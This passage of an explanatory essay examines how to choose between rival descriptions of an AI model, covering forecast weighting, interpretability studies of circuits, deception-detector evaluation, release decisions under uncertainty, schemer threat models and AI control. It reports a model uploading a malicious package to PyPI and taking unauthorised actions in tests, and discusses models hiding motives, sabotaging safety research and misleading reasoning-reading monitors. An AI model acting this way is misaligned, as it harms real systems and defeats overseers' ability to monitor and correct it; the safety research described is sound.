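You also can't tell from the weights whether the posits behind two forecasts are compatible. A's and B's forecasts would still get equal weights if A's author believed that the assistant has no views of its own and B's author believed that it has views and stands by them. If two descriptions with different posits make identical forecasts, every weight gives the same score, so the weight the software returns is meaningless.

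### When every description is false

A team will usually suspect that none of its descriptions is exactly right. Bayesian model averaging, a common way to combine forecasts, weights each description by the probability that it is the true one. *Using stacking to average Bayesian predictive distributions* (Yao, Vehtari and colleagues, 2017) calls this flawed when the truth is not among the candidates. It recommends stacking, which chooses the weights that give the best combined score on held-out cases. For two fixed descriptions, stacking produces the same mix as in the encompassing test, and it extends to any number of descriptions.

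For the sample with 45 deferrals in coding and 40 refusals to defer in chats, Bayesian averaging gives A a weight of 0.999 if the team starts with equal credence in A and B, and its future forecasts score about −0.86. Stacking gives A a weight of about 0.55, and its future forecasts score about −0.80. In more than half of samples of this size, the Bayes factor would favour one of these equally good descriptions by at least 1,000 to 1. More data would not fix this, because the chance difference between the counts of the two kinds of exception tends to grow with the sample.

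Under stacking, a weight of 0.55 no longer means that A has a 55 per cent chance of being true, and it doesn't measure how useful A is either. *Model Averaging and its Use in Economics* (2017) reports that adding clearly inferior models to a mix can improve its forecasts substantially, and that a model's weight is a poor guide to its contribution. For example, two near-copies of one description could share a large weight even though the team could drop either without lowering the score. To judge contributions, it is safer to remove one description at a time, refit the weights and see how far the score falls.

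*A Bayes interpretation of stacking for M-complete and M-open settings* (2016) justifies stacking as an approximation to the best Bayesian choice in some cases where the true model is not among the candidates. The justification doesn't extend to cases where nobody can specify a true model, although stacking has worked well there in practice. Language models are probably such a case, so the mix should be judged by its score on new conversations.

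### Tests on descriptions of language models

Blandfort and Pawar ran something close to an encompassing test on models' self-descriptions. For each of twelve model configurations, they used the average measured behaviour of the other models as the rival forecast. They then calculated a partial correlation, which measures how well a model's self-description tracks the part of its behaviour that the rival forecast doesn't explain.

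For direct self-reports, the partial correlation was +0.04 (95 per cent interval −0.06 to +0.14), so they added little information beyond the other models' behaviour. When the models saw the exact test items before predicting their own behaviour, the partial correlation rose to +0.12 (interval +0.05 to +0.20) and was positive in 52 of 87 combinations of model and evaluation. Most of the added information came from two evaluations, one of demographic bias and one of giving up correct answers under pressure. Even this gain may not reflect self-knowledge, because a model could also predict better by reading the items in a way that the forecast from other models' behaviour doesn't capture.

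Blandfort and Pawar also fitted weighted mixes of the two forecasts, one from the model's self-description and one from other models' behaviour, on the data they used for development. For demographic bias, the correlation was 0.49 using other models' behaviour alone and 0.53 using the mix. On a test of which academic subjects a model finds hard, mixing lowered the correlation from 0.78 to 0.76. A self-description could add little on that test because only about 4 per cent of the reliably measurable variation was specific to the individual model. That share was as high as 97 per cent for the tests of whether agents follow a company's policies, so the weakness of the self-reports there is stronger evidence against them.

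Correlation ignores the overall level of a forecast, so a model can understate every rate of harmful behaviour by the same amount without lowering its score. The logarithmic score would penalise this error, which matters here because the self-reports did understate harmful behaviour.

*VERBA* (2025) scores verbal accounts of how two models differ. An evaluator model receives the account and one model's output, then predicts the other model's output. One of the measures counts only the cases where the two models' outputs differ. A comparison of two descriptions could likewise count only the cases where the descriptions disagree.

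To check whether each description adds information, a team should use the same predictor and the same instructions for both, collect the forecasts separately and then combine them numerically. If the predictor instead sees both descriptions at once, a poor result may mean only that it handled the longer text badly. In *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026), predictors got a clearer signal from the single most influential sentence in a passage than from a combination of sentence-level and word-level information. The instructions should match because their wording can also affect scores. Poché and colleagues found that explicitly telling predictors to simulate a classifier generally lowered their scores.

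## What evidence from inside the model can settle

Two descriptions that make the same predictions get the same score, but they may still imply different things about what happens inside the network. Suppose one auditor thinks the assistant forms an answer and drops it when the user objects, while another thinks it never had an answer. A developer can record every number the network computes during the conversation, change some of them and run the network again. The results can settle the disagreement only if they fit one account much better than any other. Researchers who have counted the accounts that fit such results about equally well have often found a great many.

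### Circuits and causal interventions

Researchers often treat a network as a graph, where the nodes are components and the edges are connections that carry one component's output to another. A circuit is a part of this graph said to carry out a particular computation, such as copying a name from earlier in the text. To test a circuit, researchers can remove the rest of the graph and compare the circuit's output with that of the whole network.

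Recording a model's activations shows only which ones accompany a behaviour, so researchers intervene to find out which ones cause it. Ablation removes a component's contribution, for example by setting its activation to zero. Activation patching copies a component's activation from a run on one prompt into a run on another. If the answer changes, the component affects it.

Interchange interventions use the same idea to test a whole algorithm. Take XOR, a function of two inputs that outputs 1 when exactly one of them is on. Suppose a researcher thinks that a network works out P, whether at least one input is on, and Q, whether at least one input is off, and then outputs 1 if both hold. With both inputs on, Q is 0 and so is the output. With one input on, Q is 1. Copying Q from the second case into the first should therefore change the output from 0 to 1. The researcher finds the neuron that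 supposedly holds Q, copies its activation in the same way, and checks whether the network's output changes too. Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) measures how often the two agree:

IIA = (swaps after which network and algorithm give the same output) / (all swaps)

XOR has four possible inputs, so each step of the algorithm allows 4 × 4 = 16 swaps. A perfect score is 1.

### How many explanations fit one small network

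Méloux and colleagues asked whether passing these tests singles out one explanation. They trained a network to compute XOR. It had only two hidden layers of three neurons each, so they could check every possible circuit. They found 85 circuits that reproduced the network's answers perfectly. They then looked for ways to read each neuron in a circuit as a logic gate, such as AND or OR, and found an average of 535.8 valid interpretations per circuit, or about 45,500 in all. They also started from just two candidate algorithms and searched the network for places where each might be running. Each algorithm fitted the network perfectly in at least one way, and there were 159 perfect mappings in total.

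As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of perfect mappings from 8 to 3,700. Fewer than 2 per cent of the networks had exactly one perfect mapping, and none had exactly one circuit interpretation. Training a network on more logic gates at once reduced the counts up to four gates, after which the counts did not change significantly.

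A language model is far larger than these networks and also learns far more tasks, so the two trends have opposite effects. Another test suggests that scale doesn't remove the problem. In a bigger network trained to distinguish handwritten 0s from 1s, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits. If the earlier layers contain even one, the whole network has at least that many.

Some of the conflicts are milder than the counts suggest. In another XOR network, Méloux and colleagues tried 56 formulas and found perfect mappings for only four, so the test ruled out the other 52. Two of the four use the same neurons and differ only in whether each neuron stands for a statement or its negation. Either translates into the other without loss, so they are equivalent descriptions, even though they count as incompatible under the paper's definition.

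Méloux and colleagues also question whether an explanation needs to be unique. On a pragmatic view, an explanation is good enough if it helps people predict and control the network. That standard is reasonable for a team that wants to fix a behaviour it has already seen, but less helpful when two explanations imply different behaviour in an untested situation. Choosing the simplest circuit did not narrow the candidates to one. For people who want a single explanation, Méloux and colleagues suggest stricter tests, such as requiring a justification for every part of the network that the explanation leaves out.

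*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) argues that tests like IIA become vacuous if researchers can use any mapping between activations and algorithm, however complicated. It also reports that the mapping needed for a perfect score becomes simpler as training progresses. So even when a perfect score is not informative, the complexity of the mapping may be.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its title from a 2009 experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. The standard analysis of the time found "brain activity" that predicted the emotional content of the photographs. Many interpretability methods likewise produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights. The paper recommends running the same method on a randomised copy of the network and checking what more it finds in the trained one.

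It also distinguishes two sources of rival explanations. In underspecification, many explanations fit the same data, and restricting the kinds of explanation allowed can help. In overdetermination, the network contains several mechanisms that can each produce the behaviour alone, so researchers need more targeted interventions than removing one mechanism at a time.

### Rival circuits in language models

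Three studies from 2026 looked for the same problem in language models, and they disagree about whether the rival circuits are interchangeable.

Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, asked whether two competent analysts using the same tool would report compatible explanations. The task was for GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model, to complete sentences such as "After Ann and Tom arrived, Tom gave a book to" with the right name. Mahale varied seven choices an analyst must make, including the ablation method and the measure of success, using only settings from published work. Of 15,840 combinations, 7,561 produced a circuit. A fixed program turned each circuit into a short statement of its size and the layers most involved, of the kind a company might file under the European Union's AI Act.

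| Pairs compared | Pairs with different statements |
|---|---|
| All circuits | 73.2% |
| Circuits found with the same measure of success | 59.4% |
| Circuits of the same size | 27.5% |
| Circuits of the same size, with size left out of the statement | 27.1% |
| Random circuits of the same size | 42.3% |

The most common statement, at 41.1 per cent, was that the behaviour came mainly from early layers. The next, at 28.5 per cent, was that it came mainly from late layers. Differences in circuit size explain much of the disagreement, and the circuits were more consistent than random ones of the same size. But analysts with circuits of equal size would still have named different layers about a quarter of the time.

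Mahale concludes that the circuits are not interchangeable. The median pair shared only 4 per cent of their combined edges. Because circuits with different edges could still do the same thing, Mahale also checked whether they got the same examples right. They agreed on 60 per cent of examples, but almost all of that agreement would be expected by chance. They scored 0.015 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

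In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) reached the opposite conclusion on another task. The models had to continue a repeated sequence, for example by predicting D after "A B C D … A B C". The words came from four frequency bands, from rare to common, or from a control set that followed natural word frequencies. The researchers extracted three circuits for each of these five conditions in each of five Pythia models, which had 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, for a total of 75 circuits.

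The models seem to handle rare and common words similarly, even though the circuits for them had different edges. Edges found with only one frequency band also helped with the others. In every model above the smallest, a core shared by most bands recovered at least 99 per cent of the circuits' performance. Copying internal activations between bands also showed that the activations were interchangeable. The researchers call the apparent difference in processing "phantom specialization". Their test could have missed advantages smaller than about one to three percentage points, and it did not examine individual features inside a component.

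The two studies compared different kinds of circuit, which probably explains part of the conflict. A third of Mahale's circuits had only 10 of the model's 32,491 edges, and the smallest circuits were right only about half the time. Circuits that barely do the task will agree mostly by chance, whatever they compute. Mahale also used fast methods that estimate the importance of edges from gradients. Makou and colleagues rejected one such method because, at matched circuit sizes in their larger models, it recovered only 2 to 15 per cent of the model's accuracy, while theirs recovered 79 to 99 per cent.

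Weak circuits can't be the whole explanation, though. Mahale's agreement score stayed below 0.05 at every size, even where the circuits were right 95 per cent of the time. Such circuits fail on different examples, either because they compute the answer differently or because each is missing different parts of the same computation. Interchange interventions like those Makou and colleagues used would help to decide between these two explanations.

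In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Yavuz (2026) tested claims about small groups of neurons. The interpretability company Goodfire had shown that removing 18 neurons from the open model Qwen3-32B changed its answer to a riddle about *The Lion King* from "Scar" to "Simba". Yavuz used similar questions, such as who killed the father of the film's main character. To answer, a model has to identify the main character, Simba, and then his father's killer, Scar.

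For each question, Yavuz chose 12 neurons in one of three smaller models and replaced their activations with those from a simpler question, such as who the main character is. This made the model prefer the intermediate answer in 28 of 32 cases, while replacing the activations of 12 random neurons never did. Yavuz then tested all 4,096 subsets of each group and found that a few neurons were usually enough to change the preferred answer. In 17 of the 28 cases, two subsets with no neurons in common each changed it.

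These alternatives appeared in 13 of the 15 cases where the model started with only a weak preference for the right answer, compared with 4 of the 13 where the preference was stronger, although Yavuz chose the dividing line after seeing some of the data. Whether a group of neurons looks replaceable therefore seems to depend partly on how close the model already was to changing its answer. The result also shows what can change an answer, but doesn't establish that two circuits normally produce it in the same way.

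### From mechanisms to beliefs

Even if researchers found a unique circuit, they would still have to interpret its activity before they could say whether an assistant "wants approval". Philosophers have studied this step as the problem of radical interpretation, which is to work out what someone believes, wants and means without knowing any of it in advance. Donald Davidson, who named the problem in 1973, allowed the interpreter to use only behaviour. In his 1974 version, David Lewis gave the interpreter all the physical facts about a man called Karl, from which to work out Karl's beliefs, desires and meanings.

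Chalmers adds a version for AI, which starts from the computational facts, such as a network's weights and activations. The aim is propositional interpretability, which means describing the system's attitudes towards whole propositions, such as "don't kill humans", and not just which concepts are active. An ideal tool would keep a "thought log", which might record that a system has the goal of winning a chess game and gives a certain move an 80 per cent chance of achieving it. Current methods are far from this. Most find concepts, or belief-like states that someone has thought to look for, and it is unclear how to extend these methods to goals.

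A thought log would need rules for working out what a system represents from its internal activity. Under a rule based on information, a state represents whatever it carries information about, so a neuron that fires in response to cats represents cats. Under a rule based on use, a state represents cats if strengthening it makes the system talk about cats or seek them out. Chalmers notes that theories based on information work less well for abstract ideas such as democracy, and that theories based on use often leave it indeterminate what a state represents.

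The chess players from the discussion of irrational agents illustrate the difficulty. Suppose we look inside one of them and find a number for each move, and the player always picks the move with the highest number. We could label the number "how much this helps me win" or "how much this hurts my chances of losing". Under the second label, the player wants to lose and always picks the worst move for that goal. Raising a move's number makes the player choose it on either reading, so no intervention can show which reading is right. Our concept of desire rules out the second one. Chalmers argues that desiring something plausibly means, in part, taking actions one believes will bring it about.

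This principle does not settle every case. Researchers have edited a language model so that it places the Eiffel Tower in Rome and advises people who want to see the tower to fly there. But such a model does not name the Eiffel Tower when given the prompt "Rome has a tower called". It may believe that the tower is in Rome, have separate beliefs that become active in different contexts, or only associate one phrase with another. If a state's content depends only on the information it carries and how the model uses it, and two interpretations fit both equally well, then there is no fact about exactly which belief the model holds, and more recordings would not settle the question.

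This argument depends on a disputed theory of content, and it has limited consequences for safety work. Even if no exact belief explains the edited model's answers, a team can still write an if-then description of which prompts produce "Rome" without deciding what the model believes.

### Belief and acceptance

Some states guide behaviour as beliefs do but are not beliefs. *Are language models rational?* (2024) points out that a model could represent the world without having any states that meet the minimum requirements for belief, one of which is that a belief is defective if it is false. Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, develop a related worry using the philosopher Michael Bratman's notion of acceptance. Accepting a claim means treating it as a good enough basis for action, whether or not one believes it. Throughout a trial,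 for instance, a defence lawyer may accept that a client is innocent.

Researchers usually look for beliefs with a probe, a small classifier trained on a network's activations. To find out whether a network represents truth, they train the probe on activations from many statements labelled true or false, then test it on new ones. One proposed standard for belief requires that the network's internal states be mostly accurate, fit together, occur across many subjects and guide what the model does. Friedman and Duede argue that many states of acceptance would also meet this standard. An assistant that accepts a user's false claim to be agreeable could therefore produce the same probe result as one that has changed its mind.

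Beliefs respond to evidence and stay much the same from one context to another, while acceptance varies with what is at stake, so changing the situation should help distinguish them. An assistant that merely accepts a user's wrong budget total might go along with it in conversation but use the right one when asked to make a payment. Friedman and Duede therefore want researchers to start with behaviour across varied prompts, tools and conversation histories, and to use internal methods alongside it. As a precedent, they describe research on electric fish, in which biologists discovered a filtering mechanism only after watching how the fish caught prey and imitating the signals involved.

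Friedman and Duede's argument shows that a probe's success on labelled statements doesn't establish belief, but not that probes are useless for studying it. A team could vary the stakes and the evidence, and use the same probe to see which of the two the internal state follows. Friedman and Duede say that designing suitable data would be a research project in itself.

### Why deception detectors are hard to check

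A tool that reliably detected deception from a model's activations would settle many disputes about motives. But to test such a tool, researchers need examples they can confidently label as deceptive or honest. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that we lack these examples. They focus on strategic deception, in which a system tries to cause a false belief to achieve something. Labelling an example as strategic deception therefore requires knowing what the model believes and wants, which is what the detector was supposed to reveal.

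A deceptive act may be a habit with no strategy behind it. A dog that whines at the door as if it needs the toilet, then plays in the garden, may be trying to fool its owner or may have learned that whining opens the door. To tell which, Smith and colleagues suggest watching what the dog does when the owner is clearly sceptical. They see a similar ambiguity in a model that summarised loan applications. Training rewarded the model for favouring certain nationalities, while a monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The model learned to describe the disfavoured applicants more critically, which could be a plan to evade the monitor or a learned way of writing.

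A model that says something false may also be playing a part. In one honesty test, the prompt casts the model as a Secret Service agent who must answer the President's questions about a possible security breach. Gemini 2.5 Pro told the President that all was well, but it also described its own posture and tone of voice, as if it were writing a story. When the researchers asked what job the author of such prompts probably had, it often answered "AI safety researcher". An actor who says false things on stage is not trying to deceive the audience, so a detector that didn't flag the model's answer as deceptive might be right.

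Prompts may change what a model believes. After a system prompt told Gemini that it was Qwen, Smith and colleagues found it very difficult to make the model say otherwise. But after the honesty test, telling it to stop roleplaying almost always made it identify itself as Gemini again. They conclude that the first prompt may have changed the model's belief about its identity. If so, the model was being honest when it falsely said it was Qwen.

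One remedy is to test detectors only on cases where the model's written reasoning contains a deceptive plan. Smith and colleagues consider this sound for current models, but a detector that passes such a test may be detecting the written plan and could miss deception that the model never writes about. A team that wants to know whether a model lied or played along therefore can't rely on a detector alone, because the detector's accuracy depends on how someone answered the same question in earlier cases.

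### Cases in which internal evidence separated rival accounts

Internal evidence has been more decisive on narrower questions. Researchers who trained a network on moves from the board game Othello could use a probe to read from its activations which squares held black or white pieces. That result alone left open the possibility that the probe had found a correlation the network did not use. The researchers then changed the activations so that the probe read a black piece as white, and Chalmers reports that the network began to make moves that suited the altered board. This would be hard to explain if the network did not use that information.

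Yavuz's first experiment found 12 neurons that helped a small Qwen model identify capitals, but no evidence that they carried information about particular cities. The model had to choose between two cities as a country's capital. Setting the selected neurons to zero reduced its preference for the right answer by 27 per cent and had a similar effect on new questions, while zeroing random neurons had almost no effect. These results were consistent with the neurons holding the model's knowledge of capitals, but replacing their activations with those from questions about other capitals changed almost nothing. The neurons supplied a nearly constant signal that the model needed for any answer.

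Makou and colleagues checked that their methods could detect a real difference. They trained small networks to follow two rules, one for copying an item from the prompt and another for ignoring the prompt and answering from memory. In six of these networks, direct ablations showed that the rules relied on different groups of components. The methods detected this difference, which makes their earlier finding of no real difference between rare and common words more credible.

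In each case, the rival accounts implied different results for a specific intervention, and the researchers included a comparison that could expose a false positive. The tools that didn't help in the CHIVE experiments read activations without changing them. Intervening also requires a precise claim to test, such as "the network uses this number to keep track of the board." Before anyone can test "the network wants approval" this way, someone has to specify which activations represent that desire and what should happen when they change.

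A team could test the disputed claim that our assistant had an answer of its own by looking for activations that carry that answer before the user objects, then replacing them with activations from a conversation in which it favoured the opposite answer. If the assistant has an answer and weighs it against the objection, its final reply should change in some cases. As a control, the team would swap in activations from a different conversation in which it favoured the same answer, which should make little difference. If neither swap has any effect, that supports the auditor who thinks the assistant had no answer, although the team may have looked in the wrong place or missed a second copy of the answer elsewhere in the network. A positive result would show that the assistant had formed an answer and used it. To find out whether it believed that answer or had only accepted it for the conversation,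 the team would have to change the stakes.

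## Deciding what to do when the descriptions cannot be told apart

A safety team often has to act while two descriptions still fit all its evidence. It can start by checking whether any of its decisions depends on which description is true. For example, the two auditors disagree about whether the assistant had an answer of its own before the user objected. The team can warn users that the assistant usually gives way on personal questions without settling this, because the warning is accurate either way. But it does need to settle the disagreement to decide how to retrain the assistant. Rewarding the assistant for standing by its first answer might help if it has an answer of its own, but if it doesn't, the same training could teach it to defend whatever it happened to write first.

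### A decision table

Suppose a new model is harmless according to one description but will cause serious damage after release according to the other. The team assigns a probability of 0.9 to the first description and 0.1 to the second. The team can release the model or restrict it, for example by denying it access to outside systems. Losses are in arbitrary units.

| Action | Cost if harmless | Cost if dangerous | Expected cost |
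|---|---|---|---|
| Release | 0 | 100 | 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 100 = 10 |
| Restrict | 5 | 5 | 5 |

Restriction is the better choice, even though the model is probably harmless. If q is the credence in the dangerous description, release has an expected loss of 100q and restriction has a fixed loss of 5, so restriction is better when q is above 0.05.

A perfect test would let the team release a harmless model and restrict a dangerous one, with an expected loss of 0.1 × 5 = 0.5. Without the test the team loses 5, so the test is worth up to 4.5. Economists call this the value of information, and it depends on q. At q = 0.01 the team would release the model anyway, and the test is worth only 0.95. The value peaks at 4.75 when q = 0.05 and falls to 2.5 when q = 0.5. The test is therefore worth most when the team is close to changing its decision, which may be far from q = 0.5, where it is most unsure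 which description is true.

Real tests sometimes give wrong results. Suppose a test flags 80 per cent of dangerous models and 10 per cent of harmless ones. A clean result would lower q from 0.1 to about 0.024, low enough for the team to release the model, and the test is worth 2.15. If the test flagged only half of the dangerous models, a clean result would lower q only to about 0.058. The team would then restrict the model whatever the result, so the test would be worth nothing for this decision.

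### Credences that rest on priors

One objection is that the credences have no basis. If two descriptions give the same probability to all the evidence, Bayes' rule leaves the odds between them unchanged, so 0.9 and 0.1 are just what the team believed beforehand.

The team may not need precise credences. If its members' credences in the dangerous description range from 0.08 to 0.6, they should all favour restriction. Descriptions that fit the transcripts equally well may also differ in how well they fit what the team knows about training. For example, Redwood Research argues that a schemer needs an extra step of reasoning, because it seeks a high score only to serve a later goal. If training never makes use of that step, the model may lose it and become a fitness-seeker, which wants the score or something close to it for its own sake. This is a reason to give scheming a lower prior, though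 nobody has measured how much lower.

The objection is more serious when credences fall on both sides of the threshold. If one member says 0.02 and another says 0.1, and neither can give evidence for their figure, the table can't settle their disagreement. They need a rule that doesn't use credences, or a third option that both can accept.

### Worst-case rules and reversible steps

A worst-case rule chooses the action whose worst outcome is least bad. Here that action is restriction, which never leads to a loss greater than 5. The team can apply the rule without credences, but at q = 0.001 it would accept a loss of 5 to avoid an expected loss of 0.1. The rule's choice also depends on which descriptions the team considers, since someone can usually think of one under which caution is disastrous too. For instance, the restricted model might have been the only one able to find a flaw in a more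 dangerous system.

A reversible step can have a smaller downside than either full release or restriction. For example, the team could give the model to a few monitored users first, then release it fully if nothing goes wrong.

| Action | Harmless | Dangerous, and the trial reveals it | Dangerous, but it behaves well in the trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Restrict | 5 | 5 | 5 |
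| Trial, then release if clean | 1 | 12 | 101 |

When q is 0.1, the trial has an expected loss of 2.1 if it would always expose a dangerous model. If a dangerous model would always behave well until full release, the expected loss is 11, which is worse than releasing the model immediately. The trial beats restriction only if a dangerous model has less than about a one in three chance of passing it undetected. Ending a trial also can't undo some kinds of harm, such as a model copying itself to computers outside the developer's control.

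### The different risks of fitness-seekers and schemers

Fitness-seekers and schemers can behave equally well in training, for the reasons given by the behavioural selection model, but they pose different dangers later. Redwood Research gives three reasons to expect fitness-seekers to be safer. First, their goals, such as a high score, are often easy to satisfy, whereas a classic schemer's goal requires control over the world's resources. Second, separate instances usually don't share a goal, so one that seeks reward for its own task would readily report another. Third, many fitness-seekers can achieve their goals only during the current task, so they are less able to wait until they are unmonitored.

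| Decision | If the model wants reward on its current task | If the model is a schemer |
|---|---|---|
| Use a copy of the model to monitor it | The copy has little reason to hide misconduct that people could recognise | The copy may protect a goal they share |
| Offer the model what it wants in return for cooperation | May be cheap and effective | Unlikely to satisfy a wish for power |
| Rely on a limited trial | Misconduct will probably show | The model may wait for full release |
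| Give it safety research to do | The work may be good only where someone can check it | The model may sabotage work in ways that help later models |

Some motives fall between the two columns. For example, a "deployment influence-seeker" wants to be the model that does the work after release. It counts as a fitness-seeker, but like a schemer, it has a reason to hide misconduct, because developers might withdraw it if they found out.

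Planning for a schemer only partly covers the milder case, a fitness-seeker. AI control, a set of safeguards intended to work even if a model is trying to defeat them, helps against both. But it doesn't solve the problem of research that looks sound but isn't, which Redwood Research considers perhaps the biggest drawback of fitness-seeking. Better grading of safety work might help with that, since a fitness-seeker should adapt quickly to whatever earns reward. Redwood Research also expects control to become unreliable at the capability levels where fitness-seekers would be most likely to take power.

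Fitness-seekers may not stay mild either. One instance could adopt a more ambitious goal during a long task and spread it to other instances through shared notes or memory. Someone outside the company could also win a fitness-seeker's help by promising it reward. A team that bases its decision on the milder description therefore has to keep checking the model after release.

Penalising every sign of misconduct in training can also make the descriptions harder to tell apart, because it may select a model that hides its motive. Redwood Research calls its analysis of this risk speculative, and much of the analysis concerns idealised motives that real models may have only in part. The risk is still a good reason to keep some tests out of training.

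### Acting before the explanation was settled

Anthropic had to act before it understood an incident involving Claude Mythos 5. During a cybersecurity test, the model uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public registry for Python software, and 15 real systems installed it. According to the prompt, there was no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. The model may have sincerely believed that everything it reached was simulated. Or it may have been willing to risk real harm and interpreted the evidence in whatever way let it continue.

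Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, gave the first explanation, calling this and two other incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". Anthropic had already stopped all its cybersecurity evaluations on the day it found transcripts in which Claude might have reached the internet. According to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic also paused higher-risk training environments for several weeks and built a monitor that blocks attempts to escape a test environment. Anthropic was still investigating whether the models had worked out that the internet was real and knowingly ignored the signs.

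These steps made sense under either explanation, because a sealed test environment contains a model whether it is mistaken or reckless. They were also largely reversible, and by the end of August the evaluations and most of the training had resumed.

In September, Anthropic withdrew its July explanation in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), saying it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based on Claude's own statements. Researchers had edited the transcript just before the model committed to its plan, adding signs that the internet was real, and rerun the model from there. The model then said that the target might be real in about 88 per cent of runs, up from about 11 per cent, but it still acted outside the test environment in about 45 per cent, the same as before. When researchers instead added a line stating outright that the host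 was on the public internet, the model never uploaded the package by its original route, though in 22 per cent of runs it looked for a simulated way to do so.

A sincere belief that it was in a simulation can't easily explain why the model kept going after admitting that the target might be real. This behaviour fits a model that stops only when it is certain of real harm. Anthropic also showed separate copies of Mythos 5 each piece of evidence from the incident on its own. The copies judged 79 per cent of it to come from real systems, whereas the model had clearly described only about 1 per cent that way at the time. Anthropic concluded that the model was reckless and its reasoning was biased, but found no evidence that it knew it was being misleading. Its researchers sometimes disagreed about what it means for a model to hold a belief, and they did not find a single root cause.

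The choice of monitor did depend on the explanation. One of Anthropic's monitors, which read the model's reasoning along with its actions, flagged only about 1 per cent of actions because the reasoning led it to classify the environment as simulated. With the reasoning removed, it flagged about 50 per cent. But in another incident, the monitor caught an internal research model only because that model had noticed the harm and stated it. A team unsure whether to trust a model's stated beliefs can run one monitor that reads the reasoning and one that doesn't.

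An earlier decision about Mythos 5 turned out worse. Anthropic had trained two versions and given only one of them practice at accepting failure on impossible tasks. The other did slightly worse on alignment tests, within the usual variation between training runs, but employees found it much more usable. Anthropic chose that version and now considers leaving out the practice tasks a mistake. The small difference in scores was weak evidence that the two versions were equally safe, because Anthropic had never tested either one on a cybersecurity exercise that had no permitted solution and gave mixed signs of whether it was real.

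A developer can also act without settling on one description by making a separate safety argument for each. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) distinguishes known misalignment, unknown misalignment that affects a model's behaviour everywhere, and unknown misalignment that appears only in certain contexts. Anthropic considers severe misalignment of the second kind very unlikely, but thinks its safeguards are only "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe if it exists. The safety argument for this kind therefore depends heavily on the low probability Anthropic assigns to it, which is hard to check because the misalignment is by definition undiscovered.

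OpenAI has also published a finding without a settled explanation, in its study of GPT-6 Astra's poor work on safety research.

### What to record

A team that acts without choosing between two descriptions should write down enough for someone else to reopen the question. A record for the PyPI incident might look like this:

| Entry | Example |
|---|---|
| Descriptions | "It attacks only when it sincerely believes the target is simulated" and "it interprets evidence so that it can continue" |
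| Scope | Long cybersecurity tasks without the usual safeguards |
| Known disagreement set | Runs with strong but inconclusive signs that the target is real |
| Model version | Claude Mythos 5, with the prompt and tools used in the test |
| Observation that would change the verdict | Attacks become much rarer as those signs grow stronger, before anyone states outright that the target is real |

The version matters because a conclusion about one model may not hold for the next. In a simulated exercise based on the incident, Anthropic found severely harmful actions in 82 per cent of runs with Mythos 5, compared with 31 per cent for Claude Opus 5 and 33 per cent for Claude Mythos 5.1. The team should write the last entry before it runs the test, or supporters of either description may find a way to explain any result. It should also record its decision and how far its credences would have to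 move to change that decision.

Outsiders may have only the written record to go on. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) based their assessment for METR, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, solely on Anthropic's internal version of the August report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted their review, but it made no redactions.

### Adversarial collaboration

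When two groups keep defending different descriptions, they can design a test together. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman promoted this practice, known as adversarial collaboration. Before anyone collects data, the two sides agree on the experiment, and each writes down its forecast and which result would count against its view. They often ask a neutral party to run the experiment. Supporters of two theories of consciousness did this, and the results, published in 2025, challenged parts of both theories.

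This approach would suit a dispute between Anthropic and UK AISI. In a separate incident, Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions affecting real people or organisations in 9 of UK AISI's 43 test runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) notes that the two organisations analysed the incident independently. Both found Mythos 5 the most aggressive model they tested, but XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that they disagree about why newer models behaved better. The newer models may have had better training, or they may have realised they were being evaluated.

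The two organisations could agree to compare Mythos 5 with the newer models in conditions with fewer signs of a test. The newer models should keep their advantage if it comes from better training, but the advantage should shrink if it comes from awareness of evaluation. The organisations would first have to agree on what counts as awareness, because a model that suspects it is being tested may hold back or, if it thinks its targets are fake, attack more freely. In Anthropic's simulated exercise, every model that took a severely harmful action believed the situation was fake in some way.

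An adversarial collaboration takes time, so a team facing an urgent decision may have to restrict the model first and negotiate the test afterwards. The two camps may also be unable to name any experiment on which their forecasts differ. In that case, they could still check whether their descriptions support different decisions.
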